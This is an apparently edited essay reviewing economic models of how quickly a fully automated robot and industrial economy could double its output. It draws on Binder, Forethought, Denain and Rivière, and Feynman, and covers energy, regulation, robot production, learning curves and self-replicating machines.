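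The main text of his essay says that making the economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. This would mean adding three times today's capital, which takes 3 × 500 = 1,500 billion barrels. An appendix says that oil can't support much more than a doubling. It also counts the oil that vehicles, furnaces and chemical plants would use in the meantime, which seems to explain the lower limit. By either estimate, an economy that doubles every year would need an alternative to oil within about two years.

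Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its current size, and coal much longer, though burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate. Companies already turn gas and coal into liquid fuel commercially, but would have to do it on a far larger scale. Binder accepts that such substitutes exist and says his limit describes only today's methods.

As oil and gas are depleted, extracting them takes more capital, which slows growth. If extraction took five times as much capital, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 per year, and if it took ten times as much, to 0.41. An economy running on nuclear power or on solar panels with some storage could grow at 0.45 to 0.50 per year, so it would grow faster without oil and gas once the capital needed to extract them had risen somewhere between fivefold and tenfold. By switching, the economy could keep growing as oil and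 gas ran out, though more slowly than when they were easy to extract.

### Steps reserved for people

One zone of the Pacific floor has more nickel than all known reserves on land, in lumps that machines could collect from the surface of the mud. By 2025, nobody had mined it commercially. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the main obstacle was that the International Seabed Authority had not finished writing the rules.

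The effect of a rule depends on whether it adds a delay or requires human work. If a mine has to wait two years for a permit, miners can apply earlier and for more mines, as with any slow step. If an official has to inspect each new factory in person, the number of officials becomes an outside input. If inspecting new factories takes 1 percent of the inspectors' time at first and the number of new factories doubles every year, a fixed number of inspectors will be fully occupied in under seven years. Governments could avoid this by approving a standard design once and letting anyone build it, or by having AI do most of each inspection and a person sign it off.

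Repair could limit growth even without any rule. Lee argues that a robot isn't economical if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. He suspects that repair and maintenance costs are part of the reason sidewalk delivery robots still aren't everywhere, though the ones he wrote about six years ago already worked well. He also thinks that robots will often be able to do 99 percent of a job while a person has to be there for the rest, as in mining, logging and climbing telephone poles.

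A robot that works all year and needs a person 1 percent of the time uses about 88 hours of human work a year. 100 million people working full-time could support about 2.3 billion such robots, which allows 11 doublings from a starting population of one million. But people would also have to be in the right places. If each remote site has ten robots and someone must always be present, the same workforce can support only about 230 million robots, or just under eight doublings.

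How much human work would remain is a matter of opinion. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people to keep a mostly automated industrial system going, while Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI systems and robots will be able to maintain and expand themselves without human help within ten years, while Lee puts the chance of this within 20 years at less than 10 percent. Both argue from experience with self-driving cars, factory robots and language models, because nobody has yet tried to run an industry without people.

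Forethought expects AI to direct human workers at first, with robots replacing them later. During that first stage, robots can keep doubling only if each one needs less and less human work. If the workforce is fixed and already fully occupied, doubling every year requires halving the work per robot every year, from 88 hours to about five minutes after ten years.

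## The first doubling, starting from today's economy

Even if robots could take over every job tomorrow, the first doubling would take much longer than later ones, because today's economy makes too few machines and too little metal. Suppose an economy has 100 factories. Five make factory equipment, and each can equip one new factory a year. The other 95 make consumer goods. If every new factory also makes equipment, the economy gains only about nine factories in the first year. The number of factories takes three years to double, another 13 months to double again, and ten months to double a third time. Later doubling times approach just over eight months.

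Technology stays the same in this example, and only the mix of factories changes. To grow as fast as possible, the US economy would have to shift its mix in the same direction until machinery's share of output was 16 times what it is today.

### Robots in production today

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of each type the world made in 2025. The doubling times are for yearly production, based on the trend from 2022 to 2025.

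| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, manufacturers would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière think the current pace is probably anomalous. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because the machines can't yet do much useful work, so deliveries are a poor guide to how many are doing a job. Four-legged robots give a more reliable trend, because customers use them for inspection and security, and the cheapest now cost about $1,600.

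Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Robotic arms, which work mainly in electronics and car factories, are the closest thing to builder robots, and their production is growing most slowly. That growth has sped up before, when China's expansion of manufacturing ended a long plateau in the 2010s.

Manufacturers' targets can be far above their output. RoboFab, the factory of the American robot maker Agility, has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year but currently makes between 150 and 500. Denain and Rivière assume that it will eventually reach 60 percent of the target, and estimate from this that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. At RoboFab's present output, making that many would take at least 12 times as much space. Denain and Rivière's estimate is still reasonable for a mature industry,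 because car plants make about as many cars per square foot as it implies for robots.

Robots already make other robots. According to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025), an article from a Swiss business school, the Japanese manufacturer FANUC has operated a fully automated plant near Mount Fuji since 2001, where robots assemble other FANUC robots day and night. This has not made the world's robotic arms multiply quickly, because assembly is only the last step in making a robot and, until recently, few factories had a use for many more arms. Binder points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over 50 years, but because they couldn't see or think, engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense. AI that removed this expense would raise demand for arms.

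### What happened in earlier rushes of demand

Robots that could do most manual work would create a surge in demand. To estimate how quickly manufacturers might respond, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier surges, most of them in wartime. The table shows the factor by which production grew each year, before and after demand jumped. The last column converts the later factor into a doubling time.

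| Product | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Artillery shells, US and EU, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |
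| Camera-guided attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |

The yearly multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable. That range leaves out synthetic rubber, where the multiple rose more than fourfold from a start near zero, and the drones, where it rose by only a fifth. Applied to robots, the range gives doubling times of roughly 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots, and five to eight months for four-legged ones.

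Demand for robots could be much larger than demand for tanks, and it would attract more money. But the wartime governments could order car plants to switch from cars to military vehicles, while robot makers in peacetime would have to outbid the car makers.

Denain and Rivière then imagine that demand jumps at the end of 2027, when the world might be making 200,000 humanoids a year. Growth like that in the historical cases would raise production to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Their estimate from factory construction and gearbox supply is lower, because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building plants:

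- 1.5 to 3 million a year seems clearly achievable, which would mean doubling every 9 to 12 months.
- 5 to 10 million is plausible if gearbox makers expand aggressively, and would mean doubling every six to eight months.
- More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

The lower estimate is better evidence about humanoids because it covers the specific parts and buildings they need. Both estimates assume that humans do the engineering, management and factory work, and mostly leave out robots that help build robots. Denain and Rivière expect such robots to speed up production only after the first few waves, once many capable ones are in use.

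Robots could probably take over their own assembly sooner than that. Factories making 10 million humanoids a year would employ 40,000 to 120,000 people. If one robot working around the clock replaces four people, as Binder assumes, 30,000 capable robots could do all of this work. That is less than two years' production at the 2025 rate. But since assembly is a small part of a robot's cost, this would add little to growth until robots also ran the mines, steelworks and power stations.

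### Seeding a robot sector

A new industry can grow very fast while the rest of the economy supplies it. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder uses a simple model to ask how long this growth would take to double total output. Investors take part of the old economy's output every year and use it to start a sector of robots, factories and power plants. That sector reinvests everything it makes. The model has four quantities:

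- Y is the old economy's yearly output, which stays constant.
- i is the share of Y that goes to the robot sector.
- g is the growth rate of the robot sector's capital when it reinvests all its net output.
- v is the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output.

If K is the robot sector's capital, it grows by gK a year from its own production and by iY from outside. A dollar that arrives early has longer to compound than one that arrives late. Adding up all the dollars that have arrived by year t, with the growth of each, gives

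K = (iY/g)(e^(gt) − 1).

Total output has doubled when the robot sector produces as much as the old economy. To do that, it needs capital of vY. Setting K equal to vY and solving for t gives the time of the first doubling:

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gv/i).

Suppose g is 0.6 per year and each dollar of yearly output takes $3 of capital. US private investment is about 18 percent of GDP, and investment in physical capital, including housing, is about 13 percent. Binder treats 13 percent as a rough upper limit on i, because the robot sector would have no use for most of the rest of GDP. The first doubling takes 4.5 years if i is 13 percent and 12.5 years if i is 0.1 percent. Binder's own results are about five and twelve years.

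So cutting the outside investment 130-fold less than triples the time. Halving the investment leaves the robot sector half as large at every date, and it takes one more doubling, or 1.16 years, to make up the difference. A 130-fold cut is about seven halvings, which add about eight years. The growth rate matters more. If g were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the first doubling would take 6.9 years with the larger investment and almost 23 with the smaller one.

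Binder sets v at 3, roughly its value in today's US economy, where capital includes houses, shops and hospitals. This is too high for a robot sector. If the sector grows at 0.6 per year by reinvesting all its net output, each dollar of its capital must produce 60 cents of net output a year, so it needs $1.67 of capital per dollar of annual output. With v at 1.67, the first doubling takes 3.6 years at 13 percent and 11.5 years at 0.1 percent.

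In another respect, the formula is too optimistic because it assumes the robot sector grows at its maximum rate from the start. Much of the 13 percent is houses and other buildings. Builders could switch from houses to factories fairly easily, but they can't supply the machine tools to put inside. Binder had to model the industries separately to estimate how long the machine tools would take.

### A path through 71 industries

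The more detailed model starts from the actual output and capital of 71 US industries. At every moment, a planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its installed capital allows. The supply of each good must cover all the uses in the growth equation, plus what people consume. Consumption and net exports stay as they are today. A computer searches for the path that leads to the largest economy with its industries in the proportions that grow fastest.

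The planner's final goal makes little difference to what should be built early on if that goal is far enough away. Someone who wanted as many shoes as possible in 20 years would still begin with machinery and metals and build the shoe factories near the end. Similarly, a robot owner with a distant deadline has every robot build more robots before any of them do paid work. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because on a long journey it is worth driving out of the way to reach the motorway, wherever the destination is.

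Some industries double much sooner than others. Machinery and primary metals double within months because the economy now makes little of them compared with what fast growth requires. The same thing happened with fighter planes in the war. Construction takes longer, and utilities, which supply electricity, gas and water, take the longest of the four industries Binder follows. They are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital to expand.

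Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size, because all production needs energy. The table gives the years each doubling of utilities takes, not counting construction delays. The last column is the doubling time the economy approaches when it has the right proportions.

| | First doubling | Second | Third | At the maximum rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current hours | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
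| Robots and computing included, current hours | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Robots and computing included, emergency hours | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

With machines running their current hours, the first doubling takes more than three times as long as the maximum rate implies. At emergency hours, it takes about two and a half times as long. Most of the difference is gone by the third doubling. As in the calculation of the maximum rate, the cost of robots and computing matters much less than how many hours the machines run.

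When utilities double in these cases, the additional energy goes to industry, and consumption stays the same.

At emergency hours, the number of robots rises from almost none to 20 million around year four and hundreds of millions by year eight. Binder finds this broadly similar to Denain and Rivière's upper range of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. A population that doubles every year and reaches 20 million has added about 10 million in the past year, which falls within that range. But his 20 million robots are in the United States alone, while Denain and Rivière's range covers the whole world. He also leaves out the time it takes to open the first robot factories. The comparison shows that his robot numbers aren't absurd, but not that manufacturers could reach them on his schedule.

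### Saving and construction delays

In other versions, Binder lets people consume more as the economy grows. He fixes the share of GDP that goes into investment, including the replacement of worn-out capital, but doesn't let consumption of any good fall below today's level. He also adds a construction lag, where a lag of half a year corresponds to about one year of building work if spending is spread evenly over the project. The table gives the time to the first doubling of utilities at emergency hours, followed by the additional time to the second.

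| Share of GDP saved | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rate modelled | 2.4 years, then 1.4 | 4.1 years, then 1.9 | 5.6 years, then 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.6 years, then 1.9 | 4.3 years, then 2.3 | 5.8 years, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8 years, then 2.8 | 5.3 years, then 3.2 | 6.7 years, then more than 3.3 |

With half of GDP saved and a half-year lag, utilities take 4.3 years to double. The earlier result for current hours was also 4.3 years, but it assumed no delays and no growth in consumption. Binder thinks four to five years is most plausible and finds it hard to see how the first doubling could take much more than seven, unless saving were very low or construction very slow. If people saved only 20 percent of GDP, the first doubling would take just under six years even without construction delays.

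At the highest saving rate, a half-year lag adds 1.7 years to the first doubling but only about six months to the second. The lag delays the first doubling more because several kinds of factory have to expand in turn. New mills must supply metal before new machine shops can make generators, and new power stations need those generators. Binder also starts with no projects under construction, so nothing new opens during the first six months. A real economy always has some half-finished factories and power stations, which would shorten the wait a little.

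### Why saving more than 70 percent doesn't help

Saving more speeds up the first doubling only until people save about 70 percent of GDP. In the economy with 100 factories, the five equipment makers can equip about nine new factories in the first year, no matter how much people save. Giving up eating out, for example, would not increase the supply of machine tools that year.

Maintaining today's consumption also limits saving at first. If consumption stays at today's level while output grows, saving passes 60 percent of GDP only by the second year and approaches 90 percent by the fourth. Allowing the economy to save 90 percent from the first day would therefore change little.

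People don't have to live that way for long. With saving between 60 and 80 percent, total consumption rises within a few years above what it would have been with low saving, and by year eight it is far higher. In another version, consumption starts to grow steadily after one year, and utilities take 3.2 years to double instead of 2.4. Binder needs the one-year wait because several industries now sell consumers all the output that other firms don't use up. These industries must expand before they can supply more consumer goods and more capital at the same time.

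Converting existing capital could also speed up the first doubling. The United States has roughly $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, much of it in housing, shops and hospitals. Binder lets the planner scrap this capital and reuse part of its value, but doing so saves only a few months, even with unrealistically high recovery. Most of the capital is in use, and little of it would help to equip a steelworks. He finds that asking people to postpone buying durable goods has almost no effect either.

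This is compatible with the importance of converted car plants in the Second World War. Car plants can make tanks, and could probably make robots, but no one can turn them into power stations. Conversion could bring forward the first million robots by a year or more without much changing the date when electricity supply doubles.

### Full automation on the first day

Binder starts counting when machines can already do every job, and he acknowledges that this leaves out an early period of adjustment. The assumption matters most for working hours. In the emergency case, every plant runs day and night from the beginning, when the economy has almost no robots, so people would have to work the night shifts. Binder expects that more people might work in factories during the boom, and AI could direct them, as in the first stage that Forethought expects. This would help, but the additional workers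 would have to leave other jobs, and Binder's planner is supposed to maintain the supply of goods and services that those jobs provide.

If plants kept their current hours throughout, the first doubling would take 4.3 years before allowing for delays. A half-year lag and a 50 percent saving rate add 1.9 years at emergency hours. Adding the same 1.9 years at current hours would bring the first doubling to a little over six years. The true figure would probably be between four and six years, because robots could take over the night shifts partway through.

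Firms also take time to adopt a new technology. A three-year delay would stretch the first doubling, counted from when human-level AI exists, from 4.3 years to more than seven. In his August article, Binder calls a delay of a few years "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty over whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for predicting when the economy will have doubled, but not for estimating how long the first doubling takes once the AI exists.

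On the other hand, firms may expand the industries that make machinery and metals before full automation arrives, which would complete part of the transition in advance. If ten of the 100 factories make equipment at the start instead of five, the first doubling takes 2.4 years instead of three. Each time the equipment industry doubles beforehand, the first doubling shortens by roughly the time one doubling takes at the maximum rate. Binder leaves out both the slow adoption and the head start because he considers them at least as uncertain as the construction delays.

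### One planner or many investors

Binder's planner knows years in advance which industries will be short of capacity, while real investors have to guess. In the economy with five equipment makers, if investors misjudge the future and put only 90 percent of new equipment into making more equipment, the first doubling takes 3.3 years instead of three. If they put in only half, because consumer goods also look profitable, it takes 4.8 years. Moderate mistakes therefore delay the doubling by a few months, but a general reluctance to build machines that make machines could delay it by years.

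High prices would achieve some of what a planner would. Binder expects investors to bid against everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would at first become more expensive. That would make idle factories worth reopening and encourage firms to expand where shortages were worst. But high prices encourage expansion only if firms expect them to last. Shulman's account of chipmakers, who hold back because they fear a fall in demand after their plants open, suggests that many firms wouldn't build fast enough. Power companies would face a similar risk, which governments could reduce by guaranteeing to buy the electricity, as wartime governments guaranteed to buy tanks.

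The planner also has to keep everyone's consumption at today's level, which a market doesn't require. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a reader worries that robots would push down wages while the boom raised the price of energy and raw materials. Interest rates might also soar, so people who had lost well-paid jobs couldn't refinance their debts. If factories outbid households for electricity, industry could at first grow faster than Binder calculates, because he reserves that electricity for homes. Growth would then depend on how long governments allowed it, and Binder's model doesn't include a government that could ration power, tax the factories or stop the building.

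## Whether later doublings get faster or slower

Once the economy has the right mix of industries, every doubling takes the same time as long as technology doesn't change. In practice engineers would keep finding ways to make robots and factories with less work, which would shorten later doublings. Poorer ores and a shortage of land would lengthen them.

### Learning curves

Manufactured goods tend to get cheaper by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles, a pattern economists call a learning curve. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 once manufacturers have made 100,000 of them, and the cost falls by 20 percent per doubling. It then costs $80,000 after 200,000 robots and $64,000 after 400,000. If output is constant, each doubling of the total takes longer than the one before, so the cost falls more and more slowly. In an exponentially growing population, the total ever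 made doubles about as often as the population does, so the cost falls by about 20 percent each time the population doubles.

Forethought found no trustworthy data for robots, so Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates for other products, mostly from Nagy and colleagues (2013) and Bloom and colleagues (2020). The last column converts these estimates into a percentage.

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
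|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7 to 50% |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24 to 50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13 to 29% |
| Farming | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots (ARK Invest, no raw data) | 1 | 50% |

The figures for farming, chips and the whole economy measure doublings of total research spending rather than units made. Forethought considers this a reasonable substitute, because twice as many robots would provide twice as many chances to gather data and run experiments. It also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs recently fell by 40 percent in a year. If humanoid production was doubling every six months at the time, costs were halving about every 2.7 doublings, close to the figure for the whole economy. Some of that fall probably came from motors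 and batteries that other industries had already made cheaper.

If robots and everything they need take half as much work to make, the same population can make twice as many each year. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect the growth rate to double once the robot stock has doubled one to five times. The table shows what this implies if the first doubling takes a year.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for the first ten | Time for infinitely many |
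|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 hours | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 6.5 weeks | 4.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 5 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 10 | 6.4 months | 7.5 years | 14.9 years |

In the middle case, where the cost halves every three doublings, each doubling is 21 percent shorter than the one before. The doublings take 1 year, 0.79 years, 0.63 years, 0.5 years and so on, and their total approaches about 4.8 years as the number of doublings grows. The population would therefore become infinite before the end of the fifth year. That is impossible, so the learning curve must stop holding before then.

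### What could flatten the curve

Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories and machines may have less favourable learning curves than robots, which could slow later doublings. If half the cost of the first doubling is for capital whose cost halves every three doublings, and the other half is for capital whose cost halves every ten, the tenth doubling takes four months instead of six and a half weeks. If a tenth of the capital never gets any cheaper, no doubling can take less than five weeks.

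This weakness matters because experience could improve robot production the most, but robots make up little of the cost. Manufacturers have made so few humanoids that the total could double many times within a few years. But as the machine-shop example showed, even free robots would barely shorten the doubling time. Steelworks and power stations account for much more of the economy's capital, and their builders have already had more than a century of practice.

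Construction delays also weaken the effect of learning. In the middle case, the thirty-first doubling would take less than nine hours. If capital took three months on average to become useful, and this delay stayed fixed, the same doubling would take about 16 days.

A more basic problem is that past learning often saved labour, which a fully automated economy already has in abundance. Binder calculated how fast the US supply chain could have grown in different years if labour had been free, and found that the rate has more than halved since 1947. Over those seven decades, firms learned to replace workers with more and better machines. This raised output per worker and made goods cheaper, but each unit of output came to need more capital, so industry became slower at reproducing itself. Learning could still work after automation, since engineers who paid almost nothing for labour would look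 for ways to save capital instead. But a curve measured in dollars is weak evidence about how fast they would succeed.

Davidson guesses that a superintelligent AI would learn perhaps ten times as much as human engineers from each robot made. On a learning curve, that has the same effect as having made ten times as many robots, so AI would need only 10 billion robots to reach a doubling time that people would reach with 100 billion. This is a one-time gain that doesn't make the curve steeper. A reader objected that good engineers sometimes skip trial and error altogether. For example, people who understand physics can build a rope bridge that works the first time, without the thousand failures that others might need. Davidson accepted that AI could find better research methods and gain far more than tenfold, perhaps gradually enough to look like a steeper curve. He also expects learning to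 level off as a technology approaches its limits, until research produces a different technology.

### Making the same goods with less capital

Industry could grow faster even without new technology. Today's production methods suit an economy in which workers are expensive and borrowing is cheap, and Binder estimated how fast industry could grow if engineers redesigned them for the opposite conditions. He started from a growth rate of 0.68 per year, which he had calculated using the shortest demonstrated delays.

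The first change is to remove whatever exists only for human workers. A mining company with no employees needs no office block, canteen or payroll department, and its trucks need no cabs. This raises growth to 0.88 and shortens the doubling time from 12 months to nine and a half. Most of the saving comes from removing offices and other commercial buildings. Binder is more confident in this change than in any other, because an automated site clearly wouldn't need these things.

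He then assumes cheaper, less durable machines and buildings. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, a $1 million building that lasts 30 years costs its owner about $64,000 a year, while a $600,000 building that lasts five years costs $136,000. If owners could instead earn 100 percent a year on their money, the durable building would cost $1 million a year and the less durable one $604,000. An economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold in 30 years, so a building built to last that long would be a negligible part of the capital stock for most of its life.

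How much cheaper each kind of capital could be is uncertain. A foundation has to carry its load even if it is only needed for a year. Binder thinks a uniform saving of 10 percent is probably conservative. His more ambitious case uses a separate limit for each kind of capital. An AI model, Claude, estimated these limits without data on the savings anyone has actually achieved. Even that case adds slightly less than 0.17 to the growth rate.

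Better management has a limited effect on the doubling time. A US factory at the 90th percentile for productivity produces about 50 percent more than the average one from the same inputs. Binder attributes about a third of the variation between factories to management, research, computing and workers' education, which AI could improve, and most of the rest to pricing, location and measurement error. He also assumes that half of the resulting gain saves labour, which is already cheap. Forethought divided its doubling time by two to four, largely because of differences between workers and firms. Binder's more detailed treatment suggests that this adjustment was too large.

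Finally, firms could use more labour and fewer machines, because robots and computing replace a worker for about 8 percent of current pay. Binder estimates the effect from studies of how firms respond to wage changes. In his central case, half of all industries cut the production equipment they need per unit of output by more than half. But the studies covered small wage changes, and applying them to a fall of more than 90 percent extrapolates far beyond the data. He warns against taking these results too seriously.

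Old factories offer more direct evidence that production can use less machinery. A 1947 steel mill that employs fifty people and uses little capital could be a better choice for a robot economy than a 2017 mill that employs five and needs far more equipment. Binder found 97 goods he could compare across US tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, and a computer picked the combination of methods that grows fastest. Choosing a 1972 aluminium smelter also meant using 1972 construction and law firms, because those services have changed too much to mix between years.

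| Methods, with the shortest demonstrated delays | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and other capital for people | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| Also better managed, less durable and more labour-intensive | 1.28 to 1.41 | 5.9 to 6.5 months |
| Old methods for the most comparable goods, without capital for people | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| Old methods for all 97 goods, also better managed and less durable | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 4.9 months |

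Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling in four to eight months. The upper half of this range depends on comparisons he trusts less. The most comparable goods are those like electricity, which he can measure in physical units. For much machinery, he could only compare inflation-adjusted sales, and a 1987 machine tool may be worse than a 2017 model in ways the adjustment misses. He also didn't recalculate the effect of depleted ores for the redesigned economy, which would use a different mix of materials.

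The range assumes that owners reinvest everything. If they reinvested half their net output, the economy would double in about 8 to 17 months. The new designs would also take time to spread, since they apply mostly to new plants. About half the capital would still date from before the change after one doubling, and about an eighth would after three.

### Solar panels that last one year

Electricity would be the tightest constraint on a solar-powered economy, because today's panels take more than a year to generate the energy used to build them and their surrounding equipment. Most of a panel's weight protects it outdoors for 25 years, but Binder designed a system that has to work for only one year.

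The panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over soil, which robots unroll and staple to the ground. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and a square metre of panel weighs about 100 grams. Making that square metre takes 4.1 million joules of energy. In a sunny place it delivers an average of 40 watts, or 40 joules a second, over the day and night, so it generates the energy used to make it in 102,000 seconds, just over a day. Including the energy needed to make cables and converters raises this to 1.7 days if factories use the power on site during daylight. Adding batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line raises it to 10.4 days.

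The factories that make the equipment take energy to build too, and they matter more the faster the system grows. At a growth rate of g per day, the average factory is 1/g days old, so a faster-growing economy has had less time to get output from each one. Binder writes the payback time as T + Cg, where T is the payback time if factories were free and C measures how much energy goes into the factories. Growth is fastest when the growth rate equals one divided by the payback time:

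g(T + Cg) = 1

For the system with batteries and the long power line, T is 10.4 days and C is 154 (in days squared). The solution is g = 0.054 per day, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Aluminium smelting contributes most to C, followed by making the steel towers that carry the power line.

The last column of the table also includes the time needed to process materials and build the factories.

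| System | Energy payback, factories free | Shortest possible doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| On site, daylight only | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| On site, with batteries | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km line, daylight only | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km line, with batteries | 10.4 days | 16 days |

These figures assume that each factory is next to its suppliers. If materials spend up to 12 days in transit or storage at each step, the shortest doubling time is still about ten days to a month.

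The design relies on parts that no one has proved at this scale. Manufacturers don't yet mass-produce double-layer perovskite panels, and researchers have tested the batteries' catalyst for only hundreds of hours, not a year. An AI model also sized the factories, which are leaner than real ones. The design's smelter takes 16 days to handle as much energy in aluminium as was used to build it, compared with 38 days for today's aluminium industry. The doubling time is not very sensitive to how lean the factories are. If C is twice as large, the doubling time rises from 13 days to 16, and if C is ten times as large, it rises to 31.

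This is a limit on how fast the energy supply could grow, and the rest of the economy could grow much more slowly. Even if energy were free, the economy would double only every five and a half months using today's methods for everything else. Binder expects that mining and smelting could keep up with faster energy production. He is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, whose supply chains are longer and whose minimum costs are harder to work out from physics. A panel that takes only days to generate the energy used to make it removes one obstacle to very fast growth, but it doesn't show that a robot or a chip plant could be made as quickly.

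### Comparisons with living things

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought use biology to estimate the fastest doubling times that technology might eventually reach. Some bacteria double within hours, but they may be too simple to build complicated machines, so the researchers consider animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

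The Forethought post originally called this an upper bound on speed. A reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, since the cheetah doesn't limit how fast vehicles can go. Davidson agreed that the term was wrong. But he said it wasn't certain that machines could match the flies, because a fly can't rebuild an economy. It also can't follow instructions from an AI, since nobody can program its brain like a computer chip.

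Like Shulman's farm chickens, flies and rats grow from ready-made nutrients. The forum commenter lorentz manifold estimates that growing this way takes about 1 million joules per kilogram. Extracting useful elements from rock takes tens of millions.

Duckweed is a fairer comparison because it makes its own tissue from sunlight, water, air and dissolved salts, and it can still double in 1.5 to 4.5 days. But it doesn't have to crush or melt rock, and it is almost all leaf, with very little of its weight used for support. Binder's solar film is similarly thin and recovers the energy used to make it in a similar time, which suggests that thin solar collectors can do this quickly. Duckweed provides no similar evidence about motors or machine tools.

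Another reader proposed combining the fast reproduction of flies with the abilities of larger animals. Engineers would breed artificial insects that double every two days, then merge them into 100-kilogram biological robots, much as a caterpillar's tissue rearranges itself into a butterfly. Starting from one gram of insects, 50 doublings would produce enough tissue for 10 billion robots in 100 days. Davidson replied that metamorphosis changes a single organism, and he knew of no case where it merged millions. He accepted that small-scale biotechnology might overtake ordinary robots, but the proposal assumes that building something large is easy, and that is the step where reproduction in nature slows down.

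According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the time an organism takes to reproduce rises with the fourth root of its body weight, so an animal 10,000 times heavier takes ten times as long. This fits flies and rats quite well. A 300-gram rat is about 300,000 times as heavy as a one-milligram fly, so the rule predicts that it takes 23 times as long to reproduce, or six weeks if the fly takes just under two days. Extending the rule to NASA's 100-ton lunar factory gives almost three years, compared with the one year its designers chose. Factories may not follow a rule derived from animals, but if they do, smaller factories would reproduce faster.

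### Smaller machines

The engineer Carl Feynman thinks they would. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, which he published in August 2024, describes an "Autofac", a metal shed one metre across that holds a small robot and machine tools a fifth of normal size. The Autofac weighs about 50 kilograms and builds another Autofac from a package of steel castings, electronics and other parts.

Feynman starts with an ordinary machine shop. From the price and weight of its tools, he estimates that one machinist would need about a year to build a second shop, and a professional machinist agreed. A robot that never rests works four times as many hours, but he assumes it is clumsy and takes twice as long over each job. Shrinking everything to a fifth of its size also cuts the time to a fifth if the cutting tools move at the same speed as before, because they have a fifth as far to travel. The copy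 therefore takes 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks.

A machine scaled down to a fifth of the length makes its own weight in parts five times as fast, but it weighs only 1/125 as much, so it produces 1/25 as many kilograms a year as the full-sized version. Small machines are therefore useful mainly for making more small machines. Feynman would let them multiply first and build larger ones only at the end.

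Some equipment doesn't shrink well. Small machines need proportionally larger electric motors, and small ovens lose heat too quickly. Feynman guesses that a steel furnace needs to hold at least a cubic metre of molten metal. One such steel mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs, but it would be a full-sized plant, and the number of mills would have to double along with the number of Autofacs.

Different parts of production change differently with size. The time to move a tool falls in proportion to length, the area to paint with the square of length, and the metal in a part with its cube. A chemical reaction may take as long at any size. The total saving depends on how much of the work is of each kind. Suppose an economy doubles every 12 months, and half of that time goes to work that is five times faster at a fifth of the size. If the other half doesn't change, the doubling time falls to 7.2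 months, compared with 2.4 months if everything sped up fivefold.

Energy supply gains little from miniaturisation. A small solar panel catches the same sunlight per square metre as a large one, and the energy needed to make each square metre depends on the panel's thickness. Binder notes that even microscopic machines would need batteries to run at night and power lines to use energy far from where they collected it. Each Autofac uses 3 kilowatts, so a billion of them would need 3 terawatts (trillion watts), about a sixth of the energy the world uses today.

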